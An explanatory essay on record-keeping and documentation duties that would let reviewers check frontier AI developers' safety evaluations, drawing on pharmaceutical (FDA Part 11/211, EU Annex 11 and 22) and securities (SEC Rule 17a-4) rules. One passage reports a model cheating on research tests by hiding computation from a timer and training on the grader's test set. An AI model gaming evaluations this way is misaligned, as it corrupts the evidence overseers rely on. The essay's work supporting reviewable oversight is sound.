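# Record-keeping and documentation duties that make AI safety evidence reviewable

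## What makes a record usable as evidence

Record-keeping rules require an organisation to document what it did, keep the documents, and show them to someone entitled to see them. Medicine manufacturers, securities firms and company auditors have worked under such rules for decades. The European Union and several US states have more recently begun to write them for artificial intelligence, particularly for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. These companies publish claims about the safety of their own models and hold most of the evidence for those claims.

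A record is information in a lasting form that shows who did what and when. The records that matter most for an AI safety claim come from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A developer might give a model several hundred hacking problems, count the ones it solves, and conclude that the model is not yet dangerous. Anyone reviewing that conclusion works from what the developer wrote down and kept.

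Reviewers of a safety claim need the developer's own records even when outsiders can test the model. Outsiders sometimes do: SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before its wide release, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly tests new models. But a new test measures what the model does for other people on a later date, and reviewers also need to know what the developer found before release and whether that finding supported the decision to release. The developer may also have retired the version it tested. Model outputs vary from run to run, so a second score will rarely match the original exactly, and if the two are far apart, reviewers need the developer's records to find out why.

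### The layers beneath a published sentence

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, publishes a long report called a system card with each new model. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) states in one sentence, based on a great deal of underlying work, that the model does not cross a threshold called CB-2. A model over that threshold could substitute for the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon.

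The next layer down is a summary table listing five automated biology tests and the kind of weapon each bears on. The scored results are below the table. In one test, the model receives measurements on a set of RNA sequences, predicts the scores of others and designs new ones. Anthropic sampled eight attempts, and each got separate scores for prediction and design. The transcripts are below the scores. A transcript is the full text of one attempt: the inputs, the model's outputs, its reasoning where the developer captured it, and every call it made to a tool. The settings come next, and for the RNA test they included two hours of tool use, one graphics processor and an allowance of a million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). The model version is at the bottom. Anthropic saves several snapshots of a model during training and also trains a "helpful-only" version without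 safeguards, so readers need to know which of these produced a score to interpret it.

Transcripts are raw data, the first record of an observation before anyone selects, scores or summarises it. Each of these steps loses information and carries earlier mistakes forward unnoticed. Settings and model version are metadata, which a reader needs to interpret a record.

In the changelog of its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, from 86.81% to 86.57%. An improved checking pipeline had flagged 11 problems that the model solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still got 8 of the 11 right. The change is tiny, but nobody could have found the problem from the score alone, because leaked answers also count as correct. Anthropic also corrected metadata errors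 in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026). Two days after publication, it changed the effort setting listed for one best result from "max" to "high" and corrected the model's name on figures in three sections.

Accurate results can also mislead because of the model version and settings tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, criticises reports that give results only for models with safeguards on. Such a model looks less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a way around the safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) avoids this problem by stating that the testers had a launch candidate and that OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for them.

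The recorded settings should also include elicitation, which is the work testers do to bring out a model's full ability, such as refining prompts or adding tools. A low score may mean a weak model or weak elicitation, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone. Engadget reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) that the model broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts, and that AISI still described its results as a minimum. By the same reasoning, a score of 12% is also a minimum.

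### Six tests of a record

Which records would let a reviewer work down through those layers? Six tests cover most of it. (Medicine inspectors use a list of their own, known as ALCOA, that overlaps with them.)

The record should date from the time of the work. Someone who writes up a run three weeks later already knows the result, which tends to affect what they remember. Recording the runs themselves takes almost no effort, because computers can keep logs, which record events automatically as they happen. Human decisions are harder to document. If someone chooses which setup counts as the official one, or decides that a batch of results is faulty, and doesn't write down the reason that day, the reviewer will get an explanation reconstructed later.

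A record should be complete, including runs that failed and runs that staff abandoned or threw out. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated on two tests of AI research skill. In one it moved all its computation to a place where the timer did not count it, and in the other it found the grader's test set and trained on it. Anthropic left such trials out of the final scores. That seems reasonable for measuring honest skill, but a reviewer needs to see the trials to judge the decision. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report evaluations, lists the "file-drawer" risk that unwelcome results go unreported, and has reporters state whether they ran the test on earlier model versions without reporting it. Completeness is the hardest of the six properties to check, because the remaining runs don't show that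 one is missing.

A record should identify the person or system responsible for it. "Reviewed and approved" is of little use without a name. Software should be named too, because models now do some of the work. For example, the card for Claude Opus 5 has a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment". A reviewer needs to know which judgements came from staff and which from a model, including the model's version.

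A record should be unaltered, or every alteration should be visible. The usual tool is an audit trail, a log of every creation, change and deletion of a record that shows who made it, when, and the old and new values. Anthropic's public changelogs do a little of this. A stronger tool is the hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. A developer can publish the hash of a secret test plan before testing starts and later show the plan to a reviewer, who computes the hash again and compares. *Evaluation Cards* suggests commitments of this kind. A matching hash proves that the file has not changed since the developer made the hash, but not that its contents were truthful to begin with.

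A record should contain enough detail for a reviewer to redo the work. *EvalCards* (2025), a reporting framework, has developers identify the benchmark, score, metric and prompting configuration for each capability they tested, and state which languages and kinds of input the test covered. With the transcripts and scoring rules, a reviewer can score the old attempts again and should get the same number, or close to it if a person or a model did the grading. With the settings and model version, the reviewer can run new attempts and should get a similar number. Raw data also makes it possible to apply new metrics to old attempts. Anthropic decided that its old RNA metrics no longer separated recent models well and added two new ones, and calculating those for an old model requires either its original outputs or a fresh run.

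Finally, reviewers must be able to obtain the record in a file format that current software can open. In regulated industries, data integrity means the degree to which records are complete, accurate and unaltered throughout their life. A company's records can have full data integrity even if the company doesn't let anyone see them.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that its new model solves 12% of a dangerous-capability test. The developer's own limit is 20%, so it releases the model.

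Staff ran the test's 300 tasks under three setups: a plain prompt, a prompt plus software tools, and a "tuned" setup with tools and prompts that staff spent weeks refining. The model attempted each task 5 times under each setup, for 1,500 attempts per setup and 4,500 in all.

| Setup | Attempts | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1,500 | 180 | 12% |
| Prompt plus tools | 1,500 | 285 | 19% |
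| Tuned | 1,500 | 465 | 31% |

Suppose the developer kept only the plain-prompt runs. A reviewer scores all 1,500 transcripts, counts 180 successes and gets exactly 12%. The logs date from the day of the test, each entry has a name and a model version, and the hashes match. The reviewer signs off, even though the model is well over the limit once someone tunes it.

Chance does not explain the gap between 12% and 31%. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the most pessimistic assumption is that the 1,500 attempts amount to only 300 independent ones. The standard error is then about 1.9 percentage points on the 12% and about 2.7 on the 31%, and the 19-point difference is nearly six times its own standard error. Under the same assumption, the 19% for the prompt with tools has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so it is not clearly below 20%.

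Staff may have been right to set the 31% aside. Perhaps the tuned model found the answer key, which would make the result invalid. The reviewer needs the tuned transcripts to check this, which would take an afternoon.

Reviewers need the results for each attempt even to interpret the plain-prompt result. The 12% is the share of attempts that succeeded, but a misuser who can try five times cares about how many tasks the model solves at least once. The published figure is compatible with anything from 36 of the 300 tasks (12%), if the 180 successes fell five to a task, to 180 tasks (60%), if each success was on a different task.

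Only evidence outside the surviving files could have exposed the missing 3,000 attempts. This could be computing bills, staff messages, or a run register, which is a list where staff enter every run before it starts.

### Creating, keeping and handing over

The reviewer in the example could have ended up with only 1,500 transcripts in three ways. The developer might never have saved the others, might have saved them and deleted them a month later to free up storage, or might still have them but have shown the reviewer only the plain-prompt folder. The reviewer is equally misled in each case, but the legal remedy differs, because a law can impose a duty to create a record, to keep it or to hand it over without imposing the other two.

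A duty to create records covers what an organisation must write down, and sometimes the work it must do so that there is something to write down. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic held no expert red-teaming sessions on biological weapons (in which specialists try to draw dangerous help out of a model) and no trials with human participants, on the ground that the model did not push the frontier beyond Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disclosed this openly, but rules on storage or access cannot produce records of work that was never done.

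A duty to keep records sets a retention period, the time for which the organisation must hold them, and ought to forbid tampering during that time. The period has to be long enough to cover when questions about the system are likely to arise. If harm surfaces two years after release but the organisation had to keep transcripts for only six months, they may be gone when investigators need them.

A duty to hand over records specifies who may see them, how quickly, and on what terms. It need not require publication. Transcripts of a model working through virus design, for example, should not be made public, but the danger of publishing them does not justify withholding them from a regulator or auditor bound to secrecy.

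Proposals such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* and *EvalCards* set out what a published report should contain. This greatly improves the top layers of the record but does not in itself require anyone to keep the layers below.

### What developers publish today

Frontier developers publish a lot by historical standards. The card for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long and gives thresholds alongside results. For example, Anthropic set a threshold of 0.80 for two long virology tasks, and the model scored 0.802 and 0.872. The card also describes time limits and token allowances, and gives the number of attempts for several tests. OpenAI now organises its cards around its own decisions. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, lists a change log first in its contents and groups evaluations by the threshold they inform, with separate headings for informational tests.

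The published record gives less detail about the underlying results. For the biology tests on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran several snapshots and reported the highest score on each test, which is cautious for a safety claim, but the text does not give scores for each snapshot. One plot of individual RNA attempts omits the points below the median human, although lines elsewhere in the same figure show the full range. The 0.802 score is only 0.002 above its threshold, so grading one answer slightly differently might matter, and readers cannot see the answers to check.

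The sentence about CB-2 depends on some of the weakest evidence. On the automated tests, Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, and sometimes better. Anthropic's case that Opus 5 is nonetheless the weaker model draws on a small series of experiments in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 ran once and delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 ran twice, delivering 17 unranked designs in one run and nothing in the other. Anthropic says it has not done this at scale. Its conclusion may well be right, but there were only three reported runs, and two did not use the released version of Opus 5. A reviewer would want to see all three transcripts and know whether there were any other runs.

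Those transcripts stay inside the company, along with the score of every attempt, the exact prompts, the runs that staff discarded and the snapshots. Most of the evaluations on Claude Opus 5 took place in-house, so no one else has records of them. The exceptions include the RNA outputs, which Anthropic sent to Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, for grading, so a reviewer has another place to look.

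Outsiders comparing companies face the same limit. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation methods of eight developers with what the EU's voluntary code for AI models calls for, but it has to rely on what the companies have reported, which may be more or less than what they did.

Outsiders have almost no way to test some claims. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) states that "our internal measures" do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own development, and adds that external testing was consistent with this. But that pace depends on the company's staff, projects and computers over many months, and a tester with access only to the model cannot measure it.

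## Electronic records in medicine manufacturing under FDA and EU rules

Medicine manufacturers also make claims that nobody can fully check by testing the product. Staff have to dissolve a tablet to measure how much drug it contains, so they test a few from each batch and the company sells the rest. By the time an inspector from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visits, patients may have taken most of the batch. The inspector can test leftover samples, but needs the company's records from that time to judge whether it had good grounds to release the batch.

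In the US, Part 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from 1978, sets manufacturing rules for finished medicines, including which records a company must create and how long it must keep them. Part 11 of the same title, in force since August 1997, governs how a company must keep electronic records. A company whose electronic systems comply with Part 11 can still break the law by failing to create a record that Part 211 requires.

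The EU's counterpart to Part 11 is Annex 11 of its guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). The current version dates from 2011, and regulators published a much longer draft replacement in July 2025.

### Which records must exist

Part 211, available online in the eCFR, requires a separate record for every batch. The record must document each significant step, with dates, equipment, weights, laboratory results and the people who did and checked the work. The company must keep it for at least a year after the batch expires, so a medicine with a three-year shelf life needs about four years of records. For some non-prescription medicines that have no expiry date, the period is three years after distribution. AI models have no expiry date either, so counting from distribution may suit them better.

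Laboratory records must include "complete data derived from all tests" that show whether the medicine meets its specifications. This covers the sample's origin, the method, every graph and chart from the instruments, all calculations, and the result alongside the standard it had to meet. The tester initials and dates the record, and a second person initials it after reviewing the original records.

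Laboratories have argued about what "complete" data means. *How Complete Are Your Data?*, a column in the trade magazine Spectroscopy, discusses whether the term covers the electronic files from an analysis or only the paper printouts. This matters because a printout shows one version of a result, while an analyst can reopen the file and calculate the result differently. FDA's position is that a printout does not preserve the complete original when the instrument produces files that can be recalculated this way.

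Part 211 helps inspectors notice missing records by requiring records that overlap. Equipment logs list each batch in chronological order, inventory records must account for the use of each lot of ingredients, and batch records must compare actual output with theoretical output. For example, 60 kg of powder should make about 120,000 half-gram tablets. If the batch record shows 102,000, or 85%, and the company's own minimum is 95%, staff must investigate. To hide a failed batch, someone would have to alter all three records consistently, and different people often keep them.

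Before a batch is released, the company's quality control unit must review all production and control records for it. The unit must also investigate any unexplained discrepancy, even if the batch has already gone out, and extend the investigation to other batches that may share the problem. This review makes the record-keeping duty more effective because someone inside the company has to read the file while the work is recent.

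### What Part 11 requires of electronic records

Most of Part 11's requirements for records are in section 11.10, and eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* lists its eleven controls. A closed system is one where the people responsible for the records also control access to it. Companies do most of their manufacturing and laboratory work on such systems.

The first control is validation, which means showing that a system accurately and reliably does what the company uses it for. Part 11 also requires that the system be able to detect invalid or altered records. Without validation, a faulty program can produce wrong results that are recorded under the right name and time and show no sign of tampering.

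The company must also be able to give FDA accurate and complete copies in both human-readable and electronic form. With the electronic copy, inspectors can sort and search the entries and redo the calculations. The company must protect the records so that it can retrieve them throughout the retention period.

Only authorised people may use the system, and it must check that each user is authorised for each action, such as signing or altering a record. These controls matter most for administrator rights, because an analyst who has them may be able to delete a bad result, reset the clock or turn off logging.

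Part 11 requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that independently record when operators create, modify or delete records. "Independently" means the software writes the entry whether or not the operator wants one. A change must not obscure the earlier entry. Similarly, an analyst correcting a paper notebook draws a single line through the error, leaving it legible, and adds initials and a date. The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record it describes. The clause does not require a reason for the change, although reviewers usually need one.

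Other sections require a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as authorship, review or approval. According to a summary by the software firm IntuitionLabs, companies must link signatures permanently to their records, and signing without biometrics takes at least two components, typically a user name and a password. The link prevents anyone from moving a genuine approval from one report to another. Companies must also have written policies that hold people responsible for what they do under their signatures.

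### ALCOA and its extensions

Inspectors summarise these properties as ALCOA, an acronym that Stan Woollen, then an FDA official, coined in the early 1990s. The glossary in the 2025 draft of PIC/S's *Annex 11* expands it as "attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate". PIC/S, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, is an international network of medicine inspectorates that worked on the draft with EU inspectors. The longer form, ALCOA+, adds complete, consistent, enduring and available, which the glossary treats as implicit in the original five.

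Each property rules out a familiar kind of failure:

| Property | How a laboratory record can fail |
|---|---|
| Attributable | Three analysts share a login, so nobody can tell who changed a result |
| Legible | The file survives, but the company no longer has software that opens it |
| Contemporaneous | An analyst writes up Monday's weighings on Friday |
| Original | The laboratory keeps a printout and deletes the instrument's file |
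| Accurate | An analyst types 9.54 instead of 9.45 |
| Complete | The folder holds the passing run but not the failing one before it |
| Consistent | Two instruments' clocks differ by an hour, so the order of events is unclear |
| Enduring | The only copy is on a laptop that the company is about to replace |
| Available | The record exists, but staff need three weeks to find it |

The ALCOA list keeps growing. *Submission of comments on Annex 11 Computerised Systems*, from the industry engineering society ISPE, asked regulators to move to ALCOA++, which usually adds "traceable". The additions probably matter less than they seem to, because most of the list applies to records that someone has in hand. Only "complete" covers missing records, which is why the overlapping records in Part 211 are so useful.

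### Validating a system step by step

The 2025 draft of Annex 11 gives a detailed sequence for validation. For example, a laboratory buying software to calculate test results might require it to keep the old value, the new value, the analyst's name, the time and the reason whenever an analyst changes how the software measures a result.

1. The laboratory writes down and approves this requirement along with the others. A vendor may supply the text, but the laboratory has to review it, adapt it to the version it will use, and take responsibility for it.
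2. Staff assess what could go wrong and how badly it would affect patients, products or data. They use that assessment to decide how thoroughly to test each function. A silent failure here could hide a failing batch, so this requirement gets heavy testing.
3. They link the requirement to the software's design and to particular test cases. A test that staff can't trace to a requirement or specification does not count towards validation.
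4. They check the installation and settings. If the logging option is off in the laboratory's copy, a successful test on the vendor's copy means little.
5. They run the tests from approved scripts, with enough detail for someone else to repeat them. One tester changes a result and looks for the entry. Another logs in as an ordinary analyst and tries to edit the log, turn it off and change the clock. Staff also restore the data from a backup and check that the log comes back with it. They keep the completed scripts, with screen captures where relevant.
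6. They document every deviation and report the outcome before anyone relies on the system. Management may approve it conditionally with some problems still open, but only after a documented assessment that the problems won't affect products, patients or data.
7. Once the system is in use, changes go through a defined procedure, and significant ones require new validation. Periodic reviews look for unapproved changes and for the combined effect of several small ones. The laboratory does a final review when it retires the system.

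A hurried team would be most likely to cut short the fifth step, because it is natural to stop after testing that a system works. Testing whether someone could deliberately defeat the audit trail takes more imagination. A company that tests AI models has the same problem with its grading software, whose errors affect every score it produces.

### One result, calculated twice

An invented case shows how an audit trail works. A batch of tablets must contain between 95.0% and 105.0% of the labelled amount of drug. The laboratory tests this with liquid chromatography, in which a pump pushes the dissolved tablet through a packed tube that separates its ingredients. A detector plots a peak for each ingredient, and the area under the peak is proportional to the amount. Software then compares the area of the drug's peak with that of a reference standard of known strength.

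The standard gives an area of 1,000,000 units and the sample gives 943,000, so the result is 94.3% and the batch fails. The analyst sees on the plot that the software cut off the tail of the sample's peak, and moves the end point later. The area rises to 956,000, the result becomes 95.6%, and the batch passes. Analysts call this reprocessing, which changes the calculation without testing the tablets again.

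The audit trail holds these entries:

| Time | User | Action | Old value | New value | Reason entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:41 | A. Roy | Calculated result | none | 94.3% | none |
| 10:05 | A. Roy | Moved end of sample peak | 6.42 min | 6.58 min | Software cut off tail |
| 10:06 | A. Roy | Recalculated result | 94.3% | 95.6% | Software cut off tail |
| 10:20 | A. Roy | Signed as analyst | none | signed | none |

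The report that goes to the reviewer may show only 95.6%. The reviewer learns from the audit trail that an earlier result failed and that one change turned it into a pass. This doesn't prove misconduct, because software can misjudge peaks. The reviewer therefore opens the raw data and finds that the software did cut off the peak's tail, as the analyst wrote.

The reviewer then checks whether the analyst made the same change to the reference standard and finds no entry for it. With the later end point, the standard's area is 1,014,000 units rather than 1,000,000, and 956,000 divided by 1,014,000 is 94.3%, so the batch still fails. Although every entry in the audit trail is true, the reviewer finds the error by noticing the missing entry and recalculating the result from the raw data.

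The failing result also triggers an investigation under Part 211, and the laboratory has to keep that result whatever the investigation finds.

A good reviewer looks beyond the one change, checking whether the analyst reprocessed every sample that day or only the ones that failed, whether the number of samples in the instrument's log matches the number of results, and whether anyone used an administrator's account. The PIC/S draft directs reviewers to look for repeated activities, errors and omissions, and treats verifying the reason for each change as a key element. It says that reading every entry may not be effective and that reviews should target the greatest risks. Someone not directly involved in the work should do the review before the batch is released, unless the company can justify the risk of finding a problem later.

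Under FDA guidance, companies should review the audit trail as often as the manufacturing rules require them to review the underlying data, according to *FDA Data Integrity and Compliance with CGMP Guidance for Industry finalised* from ECA Academy, a European training organisation. Where the rules set no frequency, companies set one based on their knowledge of the process and its risks.

An audit trail covers only what happens inside the system while logging is on. An analyst could test a sample first on an instrument that isn't connected to the system, and a company's own administrators may be able to alter the underlying files. Tamper-evident logs use cryptography to make such alterations easier to catch, but neither Part 11 nor Annex 11 requires them.

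### FDA's retreat in 2003

Six years after Part 11 took effect, FDA pulled back from enforcing much of it. In February 2003, the agency announced that it was re-examining the rule and issued draft guidance on how it would apply the rule in the meantime (FDA, 2003). The final version, *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003), followed in August.

FDA narrowed the scope of Part 11 and relaxed enforcement within that scope. Applied Clinical Trials' *Navigating New 21 CFR 11 Guidelines* reported that Part 11 now covered an electronic record only if another FDA rule required the company to keep it or the company submitted it to FDA. A working file that staff used to prepare a submission was therefore usually outside the rule. For records still in scope, FDA said it would generally not take action over Part 11's own requirements on validation, audit trails, copying and retention.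 It relaxed enforcement further for systems already running before 20 August 1997.

FDA gave cost and innovation as its main reasons. Companies had complained that broad readings of the rule discouraged new technology without much benefit to public health and made compliance far more expensive than FDA had expected when it wrote the rule. For example, if every computer that handles a record needs full validation and an audit trail, a laboratory with an old but reliable instrument may find it cheaper to go back to paper. Pharmaceutical Technology's *End 21 CFR Part 11 Controversy and Confusion* reported that many people in the industry welcomed the change and expected a much lighter burden.

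FDA also expected to amend the rule itself, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA plans to amend 21 CFR Part 11 rules* (2003). The June 2026 edition of the regulations still contains the full audit-trail requirement.

The retreat did not change Part 211, so companies still had to keep complete laboratory data and batch records. FDA based its later work on data integrity mostly on that older rule. It issued draft guidance in 2016 and the final version, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (current good manufacturing practice), in December 2018. Part 11 Solutions' *Data Integrity and Compliance FDA Guidance* reproduces clauses from the final version, and these come largely from Part 211. They include the requirements to keep exact and complete backups, to document certain activities when they happen, and to keep originals or true copies. The penalty comes from the underlying statute,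 which treats a drug as "adulterated" if the company did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if the drug itself has no defect.

The problems that prompted the guidance appear in FDA's warning letters, which the agency publishes after serious inspection findings. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) described an increasing number of letters since 2014 that raised data-integrity concerns. Inspectors found disabled audit trails, discarded results and unreported failing results. Some companies ran "unofficial" tests, which let staff see whether a sample would pass before doing the test that counted. Others repeated a test until it gave a passing result, a practice known as testing into compliance. Inspectors also found batch records signed by people who had not done the review, and entries for activities that never took place.

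The increase came a decade after the 2003 retreat, but that is weak evidence that the retreat caused it. Inspectors may have started examining electronic data more closely, and most of this conduct violated Part 211 anyway. An active audit trail would probably have exposed the discarded results, but it would have done little to expose a false signature from someone who was logged in under their own name and hadn't read the file. To catch that, an inspector needs a second source, such as an access log showing that the signer never opened the record.

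An AI version of Part 11 would therefore also need a counterpart to Part 211. If a company had no duty to keep evaluation transcripts, even excellent audit-trail standards would apply only to the records it chose to save.

### Annex 11 in 2011 and in draft

The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) is short and leaves a lot to each company's judgement. Under its audit-trail clause, "consideration should be given", based on a risk assessment, to building an audit trail into the system. A company could consider an audit trail, document its reasoning, and decide against one. The 2011 text goes further than section 11.10 of the US rule by requiring regular reviews of the audit trail and a documented reason for changing or deleting relevant data.

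The draft removes most of the discretion over audit trails:

| Topic | 2011 text | July 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Audit trail | Company considers one, based on risk | Required wherever users can create, change or delete data or settings |
| Contents | Relevant changes and deletions, with the reason | All manual user actions, with user, time, and old and new values; the system prompts for a reason when a value changes |
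| Switching it off | Not covered | Locked on; only an administrator outside production and testing may disable it, and doing so creates an entry |
| Review | Regular | By someone not directly involved, normally before batch release |
| User accounts | Access for authorised people only | Personal accounts; a shared account that can change data is a violation |
| Signatures | Permanent link to the record, with date and time | Signer logs in again; if the record changes later, it appears unsigned |
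| Archiving | Optional, with checks that data stay readable | Protection from change or deletion, audit trails included, for the whole retention period |

The draft also keeps a company fully responsible when it relies on a cloud provider or software vendor, and the company must be able to produce and explain the documentation from its own site. Inspectors would be entitled to more usable copies, and locked files that nobody can sort or search would not be acceptable.

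ECA Academy's *Annex 11 Draft* lists periodic reviews as something the old annex did not include, but the 2011 text has a short clause on them, which the draft revision expands into twelve points. The main change is that the draft revision leaves companies less to decide for themselves. Under the 2011 text, an inspector who finds no audit trail has to challenge the company's risk assessment, whereas the draft revision makes the missing audit trail a failing in itself.

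Both versions of the annex are guidance on interpreting EU manufacturing law, not statute, and mostly use "should". For veterinary medicines, however, requirements that used to be guidance became directly applicable EU law on 16 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*. The new rules use "shall" instead of "should" and include an annex on computerised systems and data integrity.

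The new texts for human medicines were still unfinished in autumn 2026. The consultation on the guide's documentation chapter, Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on AI closed in October 2025. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an April conference that the drafting group had about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 to review and expected to finish over the summer. The inspectors' work plan, summarised in GMP Publishing's *EMA*, sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for all three. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described Annex 22 as a consultation draft whose wording might change. The 2011 version of Annex 11 appears to remain in force.

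### Test data for AI in the draft Annex 22

PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers AI models that medicine manufacturers use in critical work, such as sorting acceptable vials from defective ones. It applies to users of AI, but the test records it requires are close to what a reviewer of a frontier developer's evaluations would need.

A company must define and approve its performance measures and pass mark before testing starts. It must also approve a test plan that sets out every step and how to calculate the results. If staff leave out any test data, depart from the plan or miss the pass mark, they must document, investigate and justify it. The company keeps all the test documentation with the test data. The model's developers should never have had access to that data. The company must control access to it and keep an audit trail of who opened or changed it.

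One of the shortest clauses, and perhaps the most useful, requires the company to record which data it used for testing, when, and how many times. For example, a model that is too inaccurate to use might still have a 5% chance of passing its test by luck. If a team trains 14 such models and tests each on the same data, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is about 51%. The report on a model that passed would look normal, and only a count of how often the team used the test data would show that it had tested 14 models.

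In the earlier invented example, where the developer kept only its plain-prompt runs, a usage record would have shown 15 attempts at each task instead of five. It would not have included the missing results, but the reviewer would have known to ask for them.

Under the draft, if a company tests its model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it must also keep records of that person's review and monitor how consistently they do it. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes in Pharmaceutical Online a client whose AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems. The client's quality team approved each rating. When Bhandari's team compared several months of ratings by site, it found that problems at one site were always rated medium or low, although some should have been rated high. The client had not trained the model on that site's data. Each rating had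 looked plausible to the person approving it, and the comparison that revealed the error was possible only because the client had kept the ratings.

Large language models fall outside most of this. The draft applies only to models that always give the same output for the same input, and says that others, including generative AI, should not be used for critical work. Pharmaceutical Online reports about 1,300 comments on the draft, and Paris reports that many companies and associations wanted controls based on the risk of each use instead of a ban. The European Medicines Agency planned a workshop on the question for June 2026. If the final text allows such models, the duty to keep outputs will matter more. A company can recover a lost output by rerunning a model that always gives the same answer, but the saved output may be the only evidence of what a language model produced.

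## Record-keeping by securities firms and traders

A supervisor who suspects misconduct has to work from the records that trading firms kept, because a day of trading can't be rerun. The price of a share at any moment depends on thousands of orders from firms reacting to one another. The main US rule on keeping these records is Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. It dates from 1948 and covers broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account.

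### What broker-dealers must keep

The SEC splits the duty between two rules. Rule 17a-3 lists records that a firm must make, and Rule 17a-4 adds others and sets retention periods for them all. The current text, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, has different periods for different records:

| Record | Minimum retention period |
|---|---|
| Daily records of trades, ledgers, customer balances | 6 years |
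| Records of individual orders, business communications | 3 years |
| Terms on which a customer opened an account | 6 years after the account closes |
| Compliance and procedures manuals | 3 years after the firm stops using them |
| Reports that look for unusual activity in accounts | 18 months |
| Incorporation documents and minute books | Life of the firm and any successor |

Trading records and communications must stay within easy reach for their first two years.

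Some of these retention periods start only when something ends, such as the use of a compliance manual. A firm may use the same manual for ten years, and a customer may complain about something that happened in the ninth. A three-year period that began when the manual was written would have expired before the complaint. An AI developer's danger thresholds and test procedures raise the same problem.

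Under the rule, a firm doesn't have to store its reports on unusual activity if it can produce them promptly on request. If its software has changed and can no longer produce the old format, the firm must explain each change that affected the reports. If it can't reproduce a report at all, it must hand over the settings it used. This works because the firm has to keep the underlying account data anyway, and the same calculation on the same data gives the same report. On the same terms, an AI developer could discard summary charts but would have to keep transcripts.

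A firm that leaves the securities business must keep its records until the required retention periods end. If a cloud company stores the records, it must promise in writing not to impede an examination, and the firm remains responsible for them.

A firm that keeps records electronically must "immediately provide" any stored record that SEC staff, the industry's self-regulators or state regulators request. It must be able to supply one copy that people can read and another that computers can process. A senior executive or an outside party must sign an undertaking to download the records if the firm fails to do so. Before 2022, only an outside party with its own access to the records could sign, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2022).

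### Storage that nobody can rewrite

Producing records quickly is of little use if someone has altered them. From 1997, the SEC let broker-dealers keep electronic records only in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM (write once, read many). Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) explains that this suited firms badly because many of their working systems update constantly. Firms typically copied records into a separate archive, and Davis Polk reported that broker-dealers had long seen little benefit in that archive.

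On 12 October 2022 the SEC adopted an alternative to WORM (write once, read many) storage. Firms can now use either WORM or a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail and can re-create the original of any record that someone changes or deletes. In *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, SEC chair Gary Gensler argued that it was time to move on from a WORM-only rule after 25 years. The amendments took effect on 3 January 2023 and firms had until 3 May to comply, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Modernizes Broker-Dealer Electronic Recordkeeping Rules*.

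Suppose a clerk records a customer's order as 5,000 shares, and a week later someone changes it to 500. In WORM storage, the original entry stays unaltered and the change can only be added as a second record. Under the audit-trail method, the working record shows 500 and the original figure remains in the trail.

If it works as designed, WORM storage prevents anyone from altering records, including the firm's own administrators. An audit trail reliably reveals changes only if the people making them can't also alter the trail. The rule requires the trail to contain whatever is needed to ensure that records are authentic and reliable, but it doesn't prescribe a technique, such as a cryptographic log.

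Neither method covers what happens before a record exists. Broker-dealers must make a daily record of all purchases and sales, and WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that the audit trail applies to this daily record, not to each update that staff or software make to the information during the day. Under both methods, the system must automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately. This check would catch a file lost on the way to the archive, but not a trade that nobody entered.

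AI developers could keep transcripts in write-once, read-many (WORM) storage, since staff have no good reason to edit them after a run ends. An audit trail would work better for risk assessments, because staff may revise them for weeks and reviewers would want to see each revision.

### Reconstructing one order across several firms

One firm's files cover only its own side of a trade, but European rules let a supervisor compare the files of several firms. The EU's MiFID II directive and its technical standards require firms that do high-frequency trading, in which programs send and cancel orders within fractions of a second, to keep a time-ordered record of every order, including cancelled ones. They must store these records for five years in a format that regulators set. Exchanges must also keep their own records of all orders for five years.

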